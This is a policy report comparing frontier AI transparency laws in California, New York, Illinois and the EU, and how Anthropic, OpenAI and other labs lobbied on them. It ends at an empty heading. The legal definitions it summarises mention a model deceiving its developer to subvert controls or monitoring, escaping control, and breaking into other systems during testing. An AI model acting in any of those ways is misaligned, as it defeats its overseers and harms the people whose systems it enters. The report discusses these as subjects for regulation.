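# Why frontier AI labs endorse mandatory transparency rules that bind their competitors

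## What frontier transparency laws require and whom they bind

Frontier transparency laws require the companies building the most capable AI models to publish their safety plans, summarise their risk tests and report serious incidents to a government. California enacted the first in the United States in September 2025. New York followed that December, and Illinois in July 2026. The European Union has applied comparable duties since August 2025 under the AI Act, a much broader law.

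Companies more often lobby against new rules for their own business than for them, and much of the technology industry opposed California's SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a legislative analysis from that September, lists two industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, among the bill's opponents. But it lists Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and which the bill would bind, among the supporters. Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, both supported a stricter bill in Illinois, the Daily Herald reported.

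These laws bind a company's rivals along with the company. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the California bill, presents this as a virtue: the law would turn the labs' voluntary commitments into "a level playing field". Skeptics suspect that established firms gain from rules that burden newcomers more, or that the labs back a mild law to avoid a harsh one. How plausible these views are depends on what the laws contain, which is less than the phrase "AI safety law" suggests.

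### California's SB 53, duty by duty

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by training in stages. Most of the law's obligations fall on "large" frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Money from investors does not count as revenue, so a start-up that trained such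 a model after raising billions but sold little would not be a large developer. A small lab owned by a corporation with revenues above $500 million would be, because its parent's revenue counts.

Nearly every duty depends on the term "catastrophic risk", defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes biased hiring software, addictive chatbots and ordinary fraud.

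The central requirement is a **safety framework**, a developer's plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks (the statute's term is "frontier AI framework"). Each large frontier developer must write one, publish it on its website and review it at least once a year. The plan must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds at which the company would consider a model dangerous, the safeguards it would then apply, the security of its model weights (the trained parameters, which are all a thief needs to run the model) and the risks from the company's internal use of its models.

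SB 53 sets no standard that the answers in a company's framework have to meet, so a company may choose demanding thresholds or lax ones. But it must follow the framework it publishes, and it can be fined if it doesn't. It can still change the framework, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore goes a little beyond pure disclosure, because it holds companies to their promises.

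SB 53 requires a second document, a "transparency report", with each new model. Most labs already publish a similar document at release called a **system card**, which describes what the model can do, what risks the lab found and what safeguards it added. The law accepts a system card in place of the report. Smaller frontier developers only have to give basics such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact them. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which **independent evaluators** took part, meaning outside bodies that test a developer's models or audit its safety practice. A large developer that used no independent evaluators can comply by saying so. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but they must describe the redactions and keep the full text for five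 years.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The public has no right to see these summaries.

An **incident report** is a notice to the authorities that something has gone wrong. Every frontier developer, large or not, has 15 days from the discovery of a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Both deadlines matter less than the definition of the incident, which covers four cases:

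- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

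Under this wording, if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to report it to California until someone was hurt. The deception clause is the only one of the four that can apply before any harm occurs.

**Whistleblower protection** forbids an employer to silence or punish staff who report wrongdoing. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers their reports if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or that the company has violated the Act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows in court that her report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by "clear and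 convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report.

The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Violations include false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that doesn't publish its transparency report breaks the law but does not face this fine. For a company just above the revenue threshold for a large developer, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Penalties for multiple violations can add up, but a fine of this size does not threaten a leading lab.

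### What California left out

SB 53 succeeded a much stronger bill, Wiener's SB 1047. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the earlier bill would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training began, build in the ability to shut a model down, and put in place reasonable safeguards, subject to third-party auditing, before release. It would also have prohibited the release or use of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, to oversee the field. Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, writing that he agreed with its aims but objected to a solution not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53.

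The two bills differ most clearly on shutdown. SB 1047 would have required developers to keep the ability to switch a model off, while the July 2025 amendments to SB 53 would have required them only to disclose whether they had it. The final version of SB 53 does not mention this ability.

In July 2025 the Assembly committee also added a requirement that large developers undergo yearly third-party audits of their compliance with their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The requirement was gone by the September 5 version. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed this and several other cuts to "opposition concerns". Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They removed contractors from the whistleblower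 protections and made the assessments of internal use confidential instead of public. They also narrowed the definition of an incident so that a theft of weights counts only if it causes injury.

At least one change was less favorable to the companies. The final text lowered the casualty threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 100 people in the July text to more than 50.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

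New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than California's law, but amendments made the two similar. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that they themselves judged to create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as the companies in the bill's scope. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025 after negotiating amendments, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the amendments replaced much of the act's text with California's,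 including the test for which developers are covered.

The New York State Legislature's amending bill, *A. 9449*, omits the release ban. Several of its provisions are still stricter than California's. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Repeat violations can cost $3 million each. Large developers must file a statement of ownership and contacts with a new office inside the Department of Financial Services and pay proportionate shares of the cost of that office's work. The office can also write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so developers' duties in New York may grow without a new vote. California's legislators removed a comparable power for their Attorney General, and a state department there can only recommend changes to the definitions. New York is weaker on whistleblowers, since RAISE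 has no provisions of its own on the subject.

Illinois restored the audit requirement when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) identifies it as the first state law to make large AI developers hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* otherwise mostly combines California's document requirements and whistleblower rules with New York's deadlines and fines.

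Unlike the American laws, the EU's AI Act covers every provider of a general-purpose model, whatever its revenue. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the basic duties, which are technical documentation, a copyright policy and a published summary of the training content. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", for which the *EU AI Act* sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Act's *Article 55* requires providers above it to evaluate their models, "assess and mitigate" the risks, report serious incidents without undue delay and keep the model secure. The duty to mitigate goes further than the American laws, which only require a framework to describe how the company approaches mitigation. *Article 55* lets a company show compliance by following a code of practice, a detailed voluntary rulebook, until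 a formal technical standard replaces it.

Wiener's office also said that European companies submit their safety plans privately to a government agency, while California's must publish theirs in less detail. The office was promoting a bill at the time, but the difference matters because a published plan can embarrass a company in front of customers and rivals.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, get few exemptions. A chart in Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act* (2024) shows that free open-source models are exempt from two documentation duties but not from the four systemic-risk duties. The three American statutes have no exemption for open-weight models.

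| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers above 10^26 training operations; most duties only above $500 million annual revenue | Same thresholds; models developed, deployed or operating in New York; academic research at the state's universities exempt | Same thresholds as California | All providers; heavier duties for systemic-risk models, from 10^25 operations; no revenue test |
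| Public documents | Safety framework; transparency report per model | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form; redacted audit report | Summary of training content |
| Confidential filings | Summaries of internal-use risk, normally every three months | Same | Same | Technical documentation on request; notice to the Commission of a systemic-risk model |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | "Without undue delay" |
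| Outside audit | None | None | Every year | None in Article 55 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |

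The laws differ most in their penalties. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, a 3% fine would be $600 million, but the same company would pay at most $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states.

### Disclosure, audit and the power to block

A lab's announcement that it supports regulation is hard to interpret without knowing how strong a rule it has in mind. **Disclosure** rules require a company to publish or report what it does. **Outside audit** rules require it to let an independent party check those activities. A **power to block** allows the law, or an official acting under it, to keep a model off the market.

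Mandatory disclosure adds little work for a company that already writes safety frameworks and system cards, and the California legislature found that the major developers did so voluntarily. But a legal requirement prevents the company from quietly stopping and makes a false statement an offence.

An audit means the company is no longer the only judge of its own compliance. In Illinois, the auditor and the company may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, although the company can insist on an on-site review and restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls, and the company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. But the auditor checks compliance with the statute's requirements, and the statute lets each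 company set its own thresholds, so a lab that follows an undemanding framework to the letter should pass.

No American law now contains a blocking rule, the kind that could keep a company's product off the market. SB 1047 and the version of RAISE that New York's legislators first passed both contained a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. The surviving texts in New York and Illinois contain a registration requirement, under which no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for going without one is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. The EU comes closer to blocking power, since Article 93 of the AI Act allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

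A company can favour compulsory disclosure and oppose a release ban without contradicting itself. It can also accept an audit in one year that it would have fought in another. A lab's support for SB 53 is therefore only weak evidence of how it would respond to a proposed law that could delay its next model.

### The position in December 2026

Three states had enacted frontier transparency laws by December 2026, but only California's was in force. The codified text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) sets an effective date of January 1, 2027, the same as the Illinois act's. Large developers therefore faced one set of state duties in December and would face three in January, with the Illinois audits starting a year later.

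Congress had passed no equivalent. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections and take control in January 2027, and that the states may well act faster than Congress. Some of the demands facing the new members go beyond disclosure. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for compulsory incident reporting and for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

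The future of much state legislation could depend on **preemption**, the displacement of state law by federal law. A federal statute can set a floor, which leaves stricter state laws in force, or a ceiling, which displaces them. If Congress required only published frameworks, Illinois could keep its audit requirement under a floor but not under a ceiling. California can already accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting in place of its own, and Illinois will accept a federal substitute for its whole act if the substitute includes independent audits. In late November the leading House proposal, the FRONTIER Act, was under revision, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new draft would preempt only state laws weaker than itself.

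## What each lab has asked for, from 2024 to December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked Congress for compulsory safety rules. Anthropic supported disclosure laws from 2025 and later asked for stronger ones. OpenAI first asked California to accept federal and European commitments in place of the state's own requirements, but changed its position in 2026. The other five companies in the table have taken fewer public positions on the American bills. A dash means the company's position is unknown.

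| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | EU Code of Practice | Federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Qualified support, after amendments | Supported before passage | Supported | Supported | Signed | Changed: disclosure in 2025; testing and a power to block in 2026 |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Changed: sought substitutes for state rules in 2025; asked to extend the law in 2026 | Supported | Supported | Signed | Changed: voluntary federal agreements in 2025; mandatory rules in 2026 |
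| Google DeepMind | Opposed, through Google | – | – | – | Signed, through Google | Proposed a FINRA-style body |
| Meta | Opposed | Qualified praise | – | – | Refused | – |
| Microsoft | – | – | – | – | Signed | Welcomed "deliberate pacing"; no position on a specific rule |
| xAI | Elon Musk, its founder, supported it | – | – | – | Signed one chapter of three | – |
| Mistral | – | – | – | – | Signed | – |

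The signatures in the EU column are weak evidence of support for regulation. The AI Act binds these companies in Europe whether they sign or not, and the Code only gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. In July 2025 Mistral, the leading French developer, announced that it would sign, and its chief executive joined other European business leaders in asking Brussels to delay the Act by two years.

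### Anthropic

In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 only if legislators gave companies more freedom to design their own safety plans and cut back the penalties for lapses that had not yet caused harm. The legislators accepted some of these changes. On August 21 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that the company was not certain of this.

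The following July, Anthropic proposed a national disclosure law. The largest developers would have to publish a safety framework and a system card, and lying about compliance would be illegal, but the proposal set no minimum level of safety. Anthropic suggested the law might apply to companies with about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research and capital spending. Those thresholds would have covered some smaller companies that SB 53 largely exempts.

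Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. In its announcement, Anthropic (2025) pointed out that it already published a safety framework and system cards, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had adopted similar practices. The bill would make these practices mandatory. Anthropic argued that without it, labs could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. The company also criticized the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047, and was much harsher about that bill than Amodei had been a year earlier.

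In the same announcement, Anthropic listed improvements it wanted later. It thought developers should give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and it worried that a threshold based on computing power could miss some powerful models. It also wanted regulators to be able to update the rules, a power that California's legislators had been willing to give up. The list did not include yearly audits, which the legislators had just cut.

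Nine months later the company decided that disclosure was no longer enough. It published a proposal for a federal law on June 10, 2026, the day it unveiled its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*. The summary in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* keeps the frameworks and system cards that California and New York require, and adds these demands:

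- developers would publish regular reports on the overall risk from their models;
- at least one qualified independent evaluator would publish a review of a developer's tests and risk reports;
- developers would secure their whole development environment against outside attackers and their own staff, and share the details with a government agency on request;
- the government could "block or deter" the deployment of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm;
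- fines would depend on a company's worldwide annual revenue and rise with repeated violations.

The proposed law would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, if their developer has more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover well-funded start-ups with little revenue, which SB 53 mostly leaves out. The Indian Express expected the thresholds to cover only a handful of developers, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta.

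In an essay also called *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gave two reasons why Anthropic hadn't asked for this earlier. The first was that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Disclosure would supply the evidence for a better law later. The second was that most policymakers saw AI as an ordinary consumer technology, and measures such as transparency laws "felt like all that was possible".

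Amodei wrote that the evidence had since become undeniable. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. He now wanted regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they carry passengers. Government testers, or private organisations licensed and inspected by the government, would examine each frontier model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. A model that failed could not be released, and the authorities could reverse earlier releases. He counted Anthropic among the companies that had helped to pass SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, so he was presenting the new proposal as a step beyond them.

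In October Anthropic brought part of the proposal to California, where Newsom had convened another panel of experts. In a letter dated October 15, it recommended requiring officials to go to court to block a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. The company also opposed requiring "kill switches" that could shut down a whole model. It argued that narrower measures, such as disabling one misbehaving AI agent or cutting off one customer, would work better. By late 2026 Anthropic was asking for something close to SB 1047's release ban, with court review added, but not for the bill's shutdown requirement.

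#### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's most demanding proposals came on November 30, 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, offered what he called "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation". The essay was the sequel to one from September, in which he had proposed that labs admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and industry together govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek cooperation with China on safety. The outline has five principles, and accounts of the details come from Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and from InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a report in the Greek technology press:

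1. A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a frontier model or to use one internally. It would have to disclose serious incidents, and would share the most sensitive information with independent evaluators or regulators.
2. Government agencies, or third parties that they license, would test every frontier model for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national-security risks. The government could block a commercial release, and also training or internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
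3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the lab with roughly the access of an employee and examine its safety practices.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own capabilities without human involvement. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before it used a much more capable model to help build later ones. Anthropic planned a trial of its own with a wait of 14 days.
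5. The law would tie the pace of capability gains across the industry to progress on safety. If a model passed certain capability thresholds and its safeguards had not improved to match, the authorities could stop its training or deployment.

The first three principles extend existing duties, either Illinois's audit requirements or Europe's evaluation requirements. The fourth and fifth have no counterpart in the state laws, which do not limit how quickly a company may build more powerful models. The power to block applied to deployment in the June summary, and by November it also covered training and internal use, which come before release. Amodei wanted "a well-defined administrative process" for these decisions so that officials could not act arbitrarily or in secret.

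He wanted the rules to be compulsory because, he wrote, a single defector would be enough to put the public at risk even if most frontier companies operated safely. He welcomed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary September pledge on internal controls and outside auditors, but thought no one should rely on self-regulation alone. He did not ask for AI development to stop, calling a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. To keep China behind while American labs slowed down, he proposed blocking shipments of chips and chip-making equipment and cutting off remote access to data centres. According to InfoCom, he argued that the resulting lead would give American companies room to develop their models more carefully.

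Anthropic's position on preemption also moved. In June it said that Congress should preempt state law only if it passed a federal law at least as strong as the company's own proposal, and then only state rules on the same safety functions. CNA later reported in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* that a draft Anthropic bill would override certain state laws. By November, about six weeks after that report, Amodei wanted any federal bill to be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. The blogger thezvi quotes the passage and agrees with it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

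In the same passage, Amodei wrote that a company that complied with the new rules should still be liable for harm it caused through a lack of reasonable care, which could be expensive for Anthropic. Regulated firms sometimes seek the opposite, a "safe harbor" in which compliance protects them from lawsuits.

### OpenAI

OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Senator Wiener in August 2024 that the federal government should regulate the risks of frontier AI and that the bill could slow innovation and push companies out of California.

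A year later, OpenAI was still asking for national rules, but it also suggested an interim approach for California. On August 12, 2025, while the legislature was working on SB 53, it sent Newsom a letter about "harmonized" regulation. OpenAI (2025) recommended that the state treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if the developer had signed a parallel framework such as the EU Code of Practice, or had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main testing body for AI models.

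OpenAI said it had committed to work with CAISI and had signed the Code, so it would probably have satisfied California with no new work on the day the rule took effect. Both routes were voluntary at the time, at least under American law. There was still a reasonable case for the proposal, since writing the same safety plan for three governments makes a company no safer than writing it once. But OpenAI was asking for a substitute for state rules, and Anthropic was about to endorse the state rules themselves.

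OpenAI also urged California not to burden start-ups with duties designed for bigger companies: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." It warned of a "CEQA for AI innovation", a reference to the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, which it blamed for making housing much harder to build in the state. It proposed exempting smaller developers from duplicative state rules, and SB 53's revenue threshold provides much of that exemption. OpenAI got little of what it wanted on substitution, since California can accept a federal rule only for incident reporting and does not count a company's signature on the EU Code.

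OpenAI's announcement of its August 2025 letter neither named SB 53 nor took a side on it. In September 2026 Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, listed SB 53 first among the state laws that OpenAI "has supported", in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). OpenAI did support the law by then, but its letter, sent when the bill could still have failed or changed, had asked for something else.

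#### The change in 2026

The change became visible in June 2026, a week before Anthropic's proposal, when OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) praised SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as harmonised approaches and asked Washington to build on them. It also called for a stronger CAISI and a government-wide plan to prepare for the national-security and public-safety problems that frontier AI might cause. The year before, OpenAI had warned that the states were producing a patchwork of laws, but these three turned out to be much alike, as OpenAI had said it wanted.

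In July the company called this idea "reverse federalism", in which states copy one another's laws until they have made a national standard that Congress can adopt. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, wrote that the standard should include a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. California's law did not require audits, but Illinois had enacted an audit requirement nine days earlier. Lehane wanted states to add little more because he thought further additions risked "policy creep", and that federal experts should handle highly technical reviews and decisions about national security. He called a federal draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan a productive step forward.

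In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 by requiring developers to warn the victims when a model breaks into their systems. As Lehane restated the request in September, a developer would have to give prompt written notice if, during development or testing, its model got past another organisation's security without permission and accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential data. SB 53 requires notice only to the authorities, and its clause on loss of control might not cover a break-in that hurt nobody.

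On September 9 the company asked for mandatory national rules. Lehane wrote that voluntary commitments were no longer enough, given how much AI had begun to speed up AI research. He wanted common testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, clear incident reporting, and shared measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement. He also wanted governments to set safety standards that determined when development had to slow or stop. Such standards would go far beyond disclosure, although he did not specify their content. He urged Congress to act before it adjourned, but it did not.

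Lehane limited the proposal to the handful of well-resourced labs with the most capable models, excluding start-ups and researchers far from the frontier. He wrote that the rules should not become a policy against open-weight models "by another name", and that a federal framework should avoid "entrenching incumbents". OpenAI was thus asking for rules that would bind itself and its largest rivals and, on paper, would not burden the small companies it had worried about in 2025.

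In the same statement OpenAI endorsed four more California bills that were waiting for Newsom's signature:

- SB 813, which would set up a process for designating qualified independent organisations to assess AI risks;
- AB 1405, which would register AI auditors and set standards for their independence;
- SB 1119, which would require age checks, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots that children use;
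- AB 1864, which would make companies that sell synthetic genes or the machines to make them follow federal screening standards.

Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills, and said its position had changed because of the recent jump in capabilities. He still preferred federal rules for technical assessments but was now willing to let California start. He also qualified his July warning, saying that harmonisation "does not mean freezing requirements in place".

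#### Limits agreed between labs

Later that autumn OpenAI's leaders put more emphasis on agreements among the companies. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote on September 14 that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework with consistent requirements, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. But he did not think labs should wait for legislation, or for an exemption from antitrust law, which can bar competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. On November 22 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that all developers commit to common limits on capability, The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reported. Developers would cross a limit only after reaching a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Pachocki did not specify the first limit.

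Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, turned this into company policy in a memo eight days later. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Under the memo's two principles, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, the limits can rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and a developer must show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing a threshold. OpenAI presented shared standards as a way to keep cautious developers from falling behind the others.

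The thresholds would depend partly on **perplexity**, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with lower scores indicating better prediction. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that OpenAI considers perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and promised to publish its own results over time. In the memo, the company also complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs followed comparable standards.

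Perplexity has problems as the basis for an agreement between competitors. Pachocki has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare across labs and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI also computes its figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

Amodei's essay and OpenAI's memo appeared within hours of each other. Both would require developers to demonstrate better safeguards before passing certain capability thresholds, and Amodei praised the perplexity proposal as a step toward a common measure. They disagreed about who should decide. Amodei wanted a law giving the government power to stop training. Diario TI found that the memo relies on standards agreed between companies, gives governments no specific role, and does not explain who would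 verify compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the agreement.

OpenAI had not withdrawn its September request for mandatory rules, so the memo probably adds to that request rather than replacing it. But the memo's central idea is an arrangement in which the labs would make a very large decision about AI, whereas Lehane had written in July that democratic governments should make the critical decisions, "not solely" frontier labs.

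### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Google objected to SB 1047 in 2024 and signed the EU Code in 2025, despite its concern that the AI Act could slow European AI. It has been less clear about other state legislation. Anthropic named Google DeepMind among the labs that already published safety frameworks, but a company that publishes one voluntarily may still oppose fines for failing to do so.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an AI regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA is a private organisation funded by those firms, but most brokers must join it to deal with the public, and it can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules. Such a regulator for AI would fall between the two proposals of November 30. The industry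 would supply the money and much of the expertise, as in OpenAI's agreement between labs, while a government agency would back the rules, as in Amodei's law. When Hassabis published a paper on AI governance in July 2026, Lehane called its ideas "thoughtful".

Microsoft has taken fewer public positions. It signed the EU Code, and The Free Press Journal reported that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing" in a post after Amodei's September essay. That statement doesn't commit Microsoft to supporting or opposing any of the rules in the table's last column.

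### Meta and xAI

Meta opposed SB 1047 mainly because of its effect on open-weight models. The company, which had released its Llama models for anyone to download, argued that developers would stop releasing models this way if they were held responsible for what others did with modified copies. SB 53 also covers open-weight models, but it mostly requires developers to produce documents, so Meta's response was milder. A spokesperson called the bill a step toward balanced regulation that still had room for improvement.

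In Europe, Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta therefore has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

Elon Musk, who founded xAI, was one of the few technology executives to back SB 1047. He wrote in August 2024 that California should probably pass it and that he had favoured AI regulation for more than twenty years. He was posting personally, but he controlled xAI. A year later xAI signed only the Code's chapter on safety and security. It rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright, calling both harmful to innovation and the copyright chapter overreach.

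The Code's transparency chapter covers technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on a model. The safety frameworks and risk reports that American legislators call "transparency" are in the safety and security chapter, the one xAI accepted. On frontier safety disclosure, then, xAI agreed in Europe to roughly what SB 53 requires in California, and Meta did not.

### The trade associations

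Companies can also oppose a bill through an association without being named as opponents. Google backs the Chamber of Progress, which opposed SB 53 alongside the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, but Google is not known to have campaigned against the bill in its own name.

An association's opposition does not prove that a particular member asked for it. The Chamber of Progress says that its corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions, and large associations often take positions that some members dislike. But membership fees pay for the lobbying, and a member that disagrees can say so publicly, as Anthropic did when it endorsed SB 53 while much of the industry opposed it. The evidence on Google shows only that it helped fund an organisation that opposed the bill and did not publicly contradict that organisation.

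This opposition may have mattered more than the endorsements. The Assembly committee's staff attributed the cuts to SB 53 to "opposition concerns" without naming the opponents, and the cuts were already in the text when Anthropic announced its support.

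## The case that binding disclosure stops a race to the bottom

Safety work takes time and money. Researchers who test a model for weapons knowledge could be improving it instead, and customers can go to a rival during a month of testing before release. A lab may do this work willingly while its competitors do it too, but stop once it expects them to cut corners. If every lab reasons this way, safety effort falls across the industry and all the labs end up worse off. This is called a **race to the bottom**, and the hope of preventing one is the most public-spirited reason a company could have for wanting a law that binds its rivals as well as itself.

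When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it warned that without mandatory disclosure, competition might lead labs to "dial back" their safety work. A year later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives" could make AI's risks more acute. He favoured regulation because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes that passage while attacking his plan.

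Employees of frontier AI companies describe the same pressure. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,171 of them, says each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. The signatories, who included OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, asked for tools to pace the whole frontier, which is far more than disclosure.

These statements are evidence that people inside the labs believe the race is real, or at least say they do. Whether a disclosure law could stop it depends on what a lab gains by cutting safety and what it expects its rivals to do. A small example with invented numbers illustrates both.

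### When cutting always pays

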